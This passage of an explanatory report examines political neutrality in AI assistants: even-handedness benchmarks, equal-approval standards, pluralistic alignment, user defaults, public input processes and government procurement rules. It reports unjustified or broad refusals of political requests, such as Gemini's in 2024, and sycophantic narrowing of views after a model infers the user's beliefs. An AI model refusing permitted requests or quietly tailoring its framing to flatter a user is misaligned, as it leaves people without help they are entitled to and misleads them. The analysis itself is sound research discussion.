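| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Under 31% | Under 9% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini ranked first for even-handedness but was one of the two models least likely to acknowledge opposing views. Both results can hold because a model that writes two equally good one-sided essays is even-handed by this measure, even though each user reads only one of them. Gemini nearly always gave both sides when The Washington Post asked it neutral questions, so its behaviour depends heavily on the kind of request.

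GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt, while the other models had theirs. Anthropic has found that a system prompt can noticeably change how even-handed a model is, so GPT-5's score of 89% may not apply to ChatGPT as people use it.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Later scores appear in its system cards, which describe its tests of new models. In the June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic scored the new model within about a point of Sonnet 4.6, although Sonnet 5 offered opposing perspectives nearly twice as often. A one-point difference means little, because a minor change to how the grading software handled unusual formats had shifted older models' scores slightly.

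In September, Anthropic reported a score of 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came on requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to convince the user of a position. The test now has little room left to show further improvement.

### Models grading models

Both companies used a language model as the grader, which may fail to detect a slant it shares with the models it grades. Anthropic's grader scored Gemini and Grok above Claude, so it didn't simply favour its own family. Anthropic also had other models grade some of the same answers. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human raters in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time.

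These figures are less impressive than they look because most pairs pass. The six models' scores average about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Graders trained on similar text could also agree because they make the same mistakes.

In an appendix covering 250 prompts, Anthropic found that the scores given by Claude and GPT-5 differed most for Llama 4. Claude failed some pairs of answers that GPT-5 passed. In some of these pairs, one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people disagree, without doing what the user had asked. In others, both answers were helpful but one was clearly better argued. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether even-handedness is defined as equally strong arguments or only a helpful tone towards both sides.

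A model may also be neutral when it answers a question but not when it judges opposing stances on it. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested models in both roles on questions where people have reached no consensus. It found that how often the models stayed impartial when answering differed from how often they rated two opposing stances as equal.

### Equal approval from both sides

The people who disagree about an issue could judge whether an answer about it is neutral. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. An answer meets it if the same percentage of people on each side say that it fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible. Stray compares this to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

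Stray rejects a simpler standard, under which an assistant should never change anyone's mind. A developer could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but the model would learn to hide any fact that might persuade them. If one side has better arguments, a user who hears them should be able to change her mind. DeliberationBench follows similar reasoning in comparing changes of opinion with those in deliberative polls.

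Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a formula in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The most neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

The researchers tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, using prompts adapted from real Reddit posts. For each prompt, they collected default answers from five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence about trade-offs. Participants stated their own position on the issue, then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. On the scale below, 1 means strong approval and 0.75 means the person agreed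 with "I approve of this AI response."

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

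Grok's default answers had as small a gap as the balanced ones, but both sides liked the balanced answers more, so Grok isn't on the frontier on these averages. The other four defaults leaned liberal, but on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most of the defaults were more popular with the conservative side.

The balanced answer was the most neutral of the eight on 12 of the 20 issues. Each side's approval of it was only 0.06 lower, or about 8%, than for an answer that argued their own case. That is good news for developers who worry that partisans will abandon a balanced assistant. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on police funding. Stray and colleagues think these people objected to seeing the other side's case at all.

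The balanced answers may have succeeded partly because of their format, since GPT-5.4 wrote them all to the same short plan while the default answers did not follow one. Participants also rated replies to other people's questions, and they might be less patient with the opposing case in a reply to their own.

A more basic objection is that people can approve of a wrong answer. Stray and colleagues expect the opposing side to mark down misleading arguments, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this. The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt it, since participants in the study by Costello and colleagues rated the case for conspiracy theories as the better argued. But those participants weren't committed opponents of the theory, who may look harder for errors.

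Another objection is that treating two sides equally can preserve an unequal status quo. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval helps smaller groups, because each side's approval counts for half even if 20% of the public hold one view and 80% the other. They add that people often disagree about which side has the power.

### Is neutrality impossible?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no answer can be fully neutral. Every position on the political spectrum favours someone, including a moderate one. Respect for all viewpoints is itself a value that some people reject, and staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that an answer was neutral either, because its effects are uncertain and outsiders can't see what the developer intended. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so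 a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer.

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that he considered neutral effects impossible. Developers' standards mostly concern procedures and aims. Anthropic's matched requests test whether the procedure is the same for both sides, and OpenAI's rule against steering users restricts the assistant's aims. An assistant could meet both standards and still move opinion in one direction, for instance because one side has more evidence or because the model is better at presenting that side's arguments.

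Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways developers can still approximate neutrality, some of which conflict. A developer could give all users the same answer or match each answer to the user's views, but not both. It could also present every reasonable view, label biased answers as biased, or rely on a market of assistants with different slants. *Embracing Contradiction* reports that when Fisher's team tested nine models on 7,314 political queries, refusals scored 100% for safety but poorly for usefulness. Presenting several views was fair but risked giving users too much to read.

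Their argument rules out perfect neutrality, but one answer can still be more neutral than another by a stated standard. In this sense, the balanced answers in Stray's study were more neutral than GPT's defaults, and so were the answers that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall got by telling models to be neutral.

### Must a harmless, honest assistant lean left?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a properly trained assistant has to lean left. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, Hagendorff argues, "harmless" means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which are mainly liberal concerns. Developers' guidelines leave out values conservatives stress, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. "Honest" means following expert consensus, which people on the far right more often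 reject on climate change and vaccines. Hagendorff therefore objects to treating the lean as a defect, because removing it would make the model more harmful or less honest.

For the claim about honesty, Hagendorff cites the left-leaning reward models of Fulay and colleagues, who themselves question how well their datasets represent truthfulness.

Honesty can't explain the whole leftward lean, because American readers also saw slant in answers to questions that facts alone can't settle, such as the death penalty. Expert consensus also doesn't always support the left's position. For example, economists have doubts about rent control.

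The claim about harm has a similar gap. Opponents of abortion believe it kills a child, and many people who want less immigration want to prevent crime. A rule to avoid harm favours one side only after someone has decided what counts as harm and to whom. Hagendorff defends the usual choice partly by citing evidence that left-led governments reduce inequality and improve public health. Conservatives would dispute some of that evidence and whether those outcomes matter most.

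Developers' guidelines aren't as uniformly progressive as Hagendorff suggests. Anthropic trains Claude to respect traditional values and institutions, although it published this only after Hagendorff's article appeared. Claude Mythos 5.1 also scored 98.3% for even-handedness after training meant to make it harmless and honest. Hagendorff could answer that writing good essays for both sides doesn't show anything about a model's own values. For default framing, though, the model's answers matter more than any values behind them.

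Hagendorff also attributes the lean to training after the initial text-prediction stage. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) looks for partisan structure inside a language model and concludes that this later training leaves it intact beneath neutral-looking answers. That conclusion and the imbalance that Ceron and colleagues found in the original training documents suggest that the later training isn't the only source of the lean.

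Hagendorff's argument is strongest where the facts are clear and one party's supporters reject them more often. An assistant that corrects false claims about vaccines will then correct one side more than the other. It may look slanted by the standard of equal approval, and it could fix this only by correcting fewer errors.

### What refusal costs

An assistant that declines to discuss an election can't recommend anyone, but its refusal affects some people more than others. Someone who follows politics closely loses little, while a first-time voter may lose her easiest source of information. Silence also tends to favour incumbents, because voters already know their names. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a minority group whose members can't find out what their rights are.

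Refusals can also be slanted. If an assistant writes a joke about one party's leader but declines to write a matching one about the other party's leader, each reply might seem reasonable on its own, and a user would have to try both requests to notice the difference.

An evasive answer has similar problems. Fisher and colleagues imagine someone asking what share of a budget should go to schools. The assistant could reply that schools serve children between 5 and 18, which is true but useless. It could instead give the current share of 30%, but some users would take that as an endorsement of the figure.

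Developers have moved away from broad refusals like Gemini's during the 2024 elections. OpenAI now counts an unjustified refusal as a form of bias. In Anthropic's matched-request test, Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of political prompts (about 57 of 2,700) without a system prompt, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5. Only about 23 of Mythos 5.1's pairs failed, so if the grader fails every pair in which only one side gets help, most of Mythos 5.1's refusals must have been in pairs where it refused both requests.

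How often a model refuses also depends on what people ask it to do. When Brookings gave chatbots two political quizzes, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. In Anthropic's test, Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of prompts. The quizzes called for the model's opinion, while most of Anthropic's prompts were requests for help with an essay, story or analysis. An assistant can decline to say whether it supports gun control and still explain the arguments.

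Anthropic tests how its models handle elections with 300 legitimate requests, including help with campaign material, and 300 harmful ones, including requests for election misinformation. Mythos 5.1 refused none of the legitimate requests and nearly all of the harmful ones. Some requests are harder to classify, such as one from a user who wanted a scene for a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model helped with the scene but wouldn't write the caller's script, because the script would work just as well on real voters.

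When users ask practical questions about registration and polling places, Claude shows a banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. Assistants remain more reluctant to recommend a candidate, as ChatGPT was with the West Virginia voter whom NPR followed. Users probably lose less from this reluctance than it seems, because the chatbots in the Danish study often steered fictitious voters towards the same three parties.

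### False balance

An assistant that always presents two sides to avoid refusing can mislead in another way, through false balance. It gives a weak claim as much room as a strong one, so readers think experts are divided when they aren't. The half-and-half answer on immigration and crime is an example.

One remedy is to separate facts from values. Stray and colleagues did this when they chose their issues, asking whether people favoured a carbon tax rather than whether the climate was changing. An assistant could state that the climate is warming because of human activity, then give the case for and against the tax. Opponents of the tax can make a good argument about its cost to poorer households without disputing the science.

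The immigration question is harder to divide, because many supporters of restriction base their case on the claim that immigration increases crime. If the assistant omits this claim, they will find their side missing, and if it includes the claim with a correction, they will find their side weakened. Leaving the claim uncorrected would misinform readers. The assistant could emphasize other arguments for restriction, such as pressure on housing, but it would then be choosing the supporters' arguments for them.

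Some complaints of false balance are about values rather than facts. One participant in Stray's study disliked a balanced answer because "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Research can show whether vouchers raise test scores, but not how much parental choice should count against the needs of public schools. A developer who dropped one side of an answer after every such complaint would be taking sides on questions of value.

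### Whose midpoint?

Both developers' tests centre on the United States. Anthropic mainly used current American political debates. OpenAI began with American English and reports early signs that the same kinds of bias occur in other regions. One-sided coverage can be a problem everywhere, but the sides differ by country. An answer that gives half its space to the case for private handguns is balanced in Texas but would make a fringe demand look like a major position in Britain, which banned most handguns in 1997.

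Tests in other countries find different patterns. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a popular voting quiz, to compare models with German parties. The models, especially the larger ones, were closer to the left-leaning parties, and the language of the questions affected the result. *Testing the authoritarian bias of LLMs* found that models approved more of authoritarian leaders when asked in Mandarin than in English. A developer could therefore balance an assistant in one language and leave it slanted in another.

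Setting the midpoint by language wouldn't solve this, because Spanish speakers in Madrid and Mexico City have different parties and disputes. Setting it by country is more precise, but where a government punishes dissent, polls show what people dare to say. A single world midpoint would put an answer on gay marriage far from majority opinion in both Sweden and Nigeria.

Maximum equal approval can work with any population, but someone still has to choose the population and decide which views count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule based on group size. If an answer has room for four positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population should find its view represented. However good its arguments, a group of 10% would be guaranteed a place only if the answer covered at least ten positions. In a country where nearly everyone wants to keep homosexuality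 illegal, the people who want to legalise it might not qualify. Stray and colleagues accept that some views, such as incitement to violence, don't belong in an answer even if many people hold them, but they leave open where to draw that line.

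## Could users or the public set the default instead?

Every standard of neutrality requires someone to choose the midpoint, and at present developers choose it. They could instead let each user choose, or the public as a whole. Both ideas belong to pluralistic alignment, the study of how one model can serve people who disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three designs that much of the field has since adopted.

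### Three designs

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, often in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it.

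A steerable model adopts a viewpoint that someone specifies and must answer faithfully from it. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 30% of Canadians hold a view, a model matched to Canada expresses it in 30% of its responses.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) applies all three designs to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented example, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

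| Design | What a user reads | What a tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | One answer with the case for all three positions | Whether the answer covers each position |
| Steerable | If the user asks to put people with limited mobility first, an answer that follows from that priority | Whether the answer is faithful to the priority |
| Distributional | One position, which is broad expansion for half of users, exemptions for 30% and current access for 20% | Whether the shares match the population's |

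The distributional design is useful for simulating surveys, but it would make an odd default because each resident would get one side of the argument at random. The model could also match the population overall and still misrepresent every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of one and 20% of the other choosing option A. A model that swapped the two groups' views would still choose A half the time, matching the population overall.

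The Overton design is the closest to what most people mean by a balanced answer. It differs from Stray's standard of equal approval in that it counts viewpoints rather than sides, and a question can have six viewpoints. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, and if they are too permissive, the result is false balance. In the steerable design, someone has to decide which viewpoints the model may adopt, and a broad label such as "conservative" can lead the model to produce a caricature.

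### How many views does an answer cover?

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how close existing models come to the Overton design. In the study, 1,208 Americans wrote down their views on questions drawn from a pool of 60, voted on each other's statements, and rated how well eight models' answers represented them. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar views. A model counted as covering a view if the people who held that view rated the model's answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

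They found six distinct views on gun control. An answer that covered only stricter laws (held by about 61%) and a mixed position (about 5%) would score 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. If each view counted in proportion to its number of supporters, the same answer would score about 0.66.

The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted score, so a typical answer left most views uncovered. Taking the best of the eight answers for each view would raise the score only to 0.69. On the weighted score, seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes the threshold of 4 harder to reach. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cover more views.

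The models that covered more views tended to get worse slant scores from the American readers in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The correlation was −0.41 across only seven models, so this could easily be chance. A real link is plausible, though, because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most of what people think.

Developers may not need complex methods to include more views in an answer. In one method, Modular Pluralism, a main model combines comments from several smaller models, each trained on a different community's writing. In tests on health questions, *VITAL* (2025) found that a model covered more of the relevant values when simply prompted than when used with this method. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to cover several views on its own.

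### What preference training does to minority views

Preference training can turn a slight preference among raters into near-certainty in the model's answers. The training rewards answers that raters like and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Suppose every answer on one side of a question earns at least Δ more reward than every answer on the other. At the mathematical optimum, training multiplies the odds of the favoured side by at least exp(βΔ), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

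If a model starts out evenly split and Δ is 0.1, the favoured side appears in at least 88% of answers when β is 20 and more than 99% when β is 50, even though the raters' preference is the same. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the form of the penalty gives majority opinions too much weight, and proposes one that lets developers control the variety of answers separately.

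Early measurements fit this account. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to an international opinion survey with Americans' answers, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical. The distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after one Llama 2 model was trained as an assistant, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for a Gemma model.

However, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that some of the variety lost between answers now appeared within each answer. They put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to Llama 2 before and after this training. Before it, the model mostly argued for yes or for no, and its choice varied between attempts. Afterwards, it gave much the same answer each time, but that answer usually presented both sides. Since a user normally reads only one answer, this is an improvement for default framing,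 although two sides are still far fewer than six views.

Preference training also can't teach a model to give answers that raters never see. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about which chatbot responses they preferred. For instance, when someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people prefer a reply that draws on faith and others prefer a secular one. The English responses of 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences, because nearly all the responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression.

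Raters usually compare responses written by a model. When Zhang and colleagues had models write sets of four responses, an average of only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values, so a rater who wanted such a response usually could not choose one. Asking for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%, so the models could already write them but rarely did by default.

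One-sided training can also eventually damage a model's ability to argue from the other side when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models towards one side of six cultural divides, such as individualism against collectivism, using everyday dilemmas with two possible answers. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, even on topics that weren't in the training. They also got worse at answering from the other side when told to. In most of these failures, the model couldn't identify which answer fitted the view it had been asked to take.

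Further training in matching answers to viewpoints repaired the damage in a Llama model, raising its score from near zero to over 90% on both tasks, and the model largely kept its trained default. Dierking and colleagues made their training one-sided on purpose, whereas developers train assistants on many goals at once, so ChatGPT and Claude have probably lost less of their ability to adopt other viewpoints. But a settings menu for viewpoints works only if the model can adopt the one the user chooses.

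Dierking and colleagues also propose letting the developer set a target for how often each viewpoint appears. If ordinary training would give a viewpoint the share p and the target is q, its new share is proportional to p^(1−α) × q^α, where α runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it). For example, if training would give two viewpoints shares of 99% and 1%, a target of 50% each with α at 0.5 would change them to about 91% and 9%. In early tests, the method moved a small model's answers towards the target, but the developer would still choose that target.

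### Settings that few people change

ChatGPT users can write custom instructions that apply to every conversation, choose a preset personality, and let the app remember details from earlier chats. Claude and Gemini have similar features. Custom instructions are the most useful for changing a default framing, because a user can write "give me the strongest case on each side" or "answer as a libertarian would". The preset personalities mostly change tone, making the assistant friendlier or blunter, so a user who wants different framing has to describe it in words.

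Research on defaults suggests that few users will change a default framing. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation rose from about half to 86%, though anyone could opt in before the change and opt out after it. Many employees also kept the preset contribution and fund, which few earlier employees had chosen. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with wide variation. Defaults had larger effects when people took them as a recommendation, and many users might take an assistant's ordinary answer that way.

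Software users also tend to keep default settings. The usability researcher Jared Spool collected settings files from several hundred Microsoft Word users and found that fewer than 5% had changed anything. In August 2025, ChatGPT began switching automatically to slower reasoning models, which users previously had to select themselves. Sam Altman said that the share of free users who used one on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Usage limits may partly explain the earlier figures, but most subscribers were evidently not using a feature they paid for.

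If 5% of users completely removed a slant from their assistant's framing, the slant's average effect across all users would fall by only a twentieth, because the other 95% would still get the developer's framing. Those 5% would probably also be people who follow politics closely, whose opinions are the hardest to move. OpenAI offers personalisation partly because no single set of behaviours suits everyone, but concedes in *Collective alignment* (2025) that "the defaults of a model are powerful".

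A developer could require every user to choose from a menu of viewpoints. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. When the preset answer was no, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% when it was yes and 79% when there was no preset. Requiring a choice can reveal what people want. But someone would have to write the menu, and many users who came for something unrelated, such as a recipe, would pick the first option to get past it.

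### Echo chambers, chosen and unchosen

The main objection to letting users choose a viewpoint is that they would choose their own and stop hearing others. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) found some support for this in *Generative Echo Chamber?*. People who researched a topic with an AI search assistant asked more one-sided questions than people who used ordinary web search, and their questions were even more one-sided when the assistant agreed with them.

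One reply is that people already choose their newspapers, and few would want a regulator to stop them. Some evidence also suggests that like-minded sources do less harm than people fear. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut the like-minded content in 23,000 users' feeds by about a third for three months around the 2020 US election. They found no measurable effect on polarisation.

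But choosing a newspaper or other news source can keep people from learning things. When David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month, the viewers learned facts that Fox had covered less and changed some of their opinions. An assistant could limit what people learn more thoroughly than a newspaper, because it can apply the chosen viewpoint to a question about rent or vaccines that no newspaper covered that day. Unlike a newspaper, it can also give the opposing case on request.

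The objection is more serious when the user hasn't chosen anything. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with individual claims taken from comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads. The answers covered fewer of the claims when the models knew what the user believed. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, so the claims aren't a fair sample of public opinion, but the drop is consistent with the sycophancy that other researchers have measured.

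If an assistant gives someone fewer opposing arguments because she mentioned a belief in passing, she hasn't asked for this and won't know it is happening. A reader who buys a left-wing newspaper, by contrast, knows what she has bought and can buy another. The assistant may also guess wrong, and memory makes this more likely because a detail from one conversation can affect another months later.

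Wu and Bodhwani distinguish personalisation from pluralism. An assistant that predicted each user's preferences perfectly could satisfy everyone without showing anyone a second view. A viewpoint setting would be easier to defend if the assistant displayed it, let users switch it off in one step, and gave the same facts under every option. Users can't switch off an inferred viewpoint unless the developer tells them the assistant has inferred one.

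### Three attempts to ask the public

Since most people will keep the default, developers could give the public a say in choosing it. In the earliest large attempt, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). In 2025, OpenAI compared people's preferences with its Model Spec. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested AI agents that speak for people in policy discussions (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*).

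| | Huang and colleagues | OpenAI | Anthis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | 746 US adults, each grouped with four simulated people |
| How the process combined views | Votes on short statements, keeping those popular in every opinion group | Rankings of sample answers, from which researchers and a model inferred new rules | A discussion among AI agents, which another model turned into a budget |
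| What changed | The constitution of an experimental model | Parts of the Model Spec | Nothing outside the experiment |
| Who had the final say | The research team | OpenAI's internal reviewers | The model that wrote the budget |

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants submitted 1,127 statements, such as "AI should be respectful", and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements they judged hateful, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275. They used the voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups, and scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, but it was stricter than that because a statement needed high agreement in both groups to score well.

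Suppose one group is twice the size of the other, and 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Roughly three-quarters of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. It would fail, because the lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored about 0.72. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each.

This rule protects a minority large enough to form its own group. It does much less for a small one, such as a religious community of 1%, whose ten or so members in the sample would be counted in a larger group. The rule also tends to filter out contested principles. Nearly everyone can agree that an assistant should be unbiased, but that principle doesn't determine whether an answer about the minimum wage should start with pay or jobs.

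About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at language and maths. It was also more likely to explain why the moon landings were real. But the two models didn't differ measurably in which American political groups they resembled most. The public's model resembled every group slightly less, probably because it more often declined to give opinions.

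Anthropic later added one principle from this work to the constitution of the Claude models people use, according to its Claude 3 model card (2024). The principle encourages respect for disability rights.

In OpenAI's collective alignment project, each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec, and the rankings matched about 80% of the time. This is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds, because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preferences, and its rankings might have matched people's even without the Spec. The disagreements clustered around some of the most contested subjects: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

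OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". Its reviewers also considered risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. This was reasonable, but it left the company to decide when the public's preferences counted. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

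*Representative agents.* Most people have no time to debate AI policy, which limits the other two experiments in practice. In the DeepMind experiment, an agent instead interviews a person and then argues on their behalf. Each participant tried this, joined a discussion with AI agents directly, and gave an interview to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. The task was to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities.

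Participants rated the direct discussion 7.6 on a ten-point scale, the representative agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, but that figure comes from a longer questionnaire. On the ten-point scale, the agents closed a little over half of the gap. Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt that the agent "was steamrolled".

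In a separate set of 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence on the budget if they spoke later, ran on Claude, or were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. People who learned this could get more than their share, and 80% of the human participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation. When the agents discussed open-ended policy statements instead of budgets, they agreed at the earliest possible moment in all 1,000 discussions, which would make them poor representatives on abortion.

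A public process that uses agents to correct a model's slant could also reproduce that slant. Anthis and colleagues cite Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024), who found that agents playing opposing political roles drifted towards the underlying model's leanings as they debated.

### Majorities and the final say

None of the three groups represented everyone an assistant serves. Huang and colleagues excluded people who hadn't heard of generative AI, and OpenAI required participants to read English. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, far more than the country's share of the world's population. A larger sample would make the results more precise, but it wouldn't settle whether an assistant used in both the United States and Iran should follow the views of one public or several. OpenAI suggests that future work could define multiple defaults for different perspectives.

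A perfectly representative public can also be wrong. When Gallup asked Americans in 1958 about marriage between Black and white people, 4% approved. An assistant whose answers matched the distribution of public opinion then would have defended such marriages in one answer out of 25, and a constitution based on consensus would have left out any support for them. Voting is the wrong method for factual questions, since the number of people who believe rent control increases the supply of housing has no bearing on whether it does.

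The public has a stronger claim to decide how an assistant should behave when values conflict, including how much space to give a minority view and when to decline to answer. Even on these questions, a public process would need limits that a majority couldn't remove, and someone would have to write those limits.

None of these processes binds a deployed assistant, and no major developer appears to have promised to adopt whatever the public decides. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism and says public input is less likely to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules. A developer could go further by committing to publish every proposal with its reasons for accepting or rejecting it. Even a binding vote would determine only the written rules, though, and Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether their model followed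 the rules the public had chosen.

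## What can governments require?

Developers don't have to follow the public's wishes about political answers unless a law requires it. By December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China all had rules that could affect those answers, but only China's rules dictated what publicly available assistants could express.

| | Who must comply | What the rules in force require |
|---|---|---|
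| United States | Companies that supply language models to federal agencies | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity, and notice to the government of changes that increase bias |
| European Union | Companies that offer assistants or large models in the EU | Telling users they are talking to an AI, avoiding seriously harmful manipulation, and assessing the risks of the largest models |
| China | Companies that offer chatbots to the public in mainland China | Content that upholds "core socialist values", with tests before launch |

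### What the US government will buy

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said (Axios, 2025). The order covers only models that federal agencies buy, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate the private market.

Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them.

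That last rule covers only intentional slant, but much of the slant in assistants probably comes from training text and raters' preferences that nobody chose for political reasons. Vendors can also meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specification or test results, so the order partly rewards them for disclosing a slant rather than removing it.

The White House budget office then issued instructions for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which repeated both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model and its tests, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts, for bias tests that use matched political prompts, and for any changes the vendor made to comply with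 another government's rules. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in May. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted three versions of a contract clause. The March 2026 draft required "commercial efforts" to comply with the neutrality principle and named DEI, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The law firm Jenner & Block noted that the June draft was stricter because it required contractors to ensure compliance, not just make efforts to comply. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia then objected to parts of the draft, and the "unbiased AI principles" were among the industry's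 complaints (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

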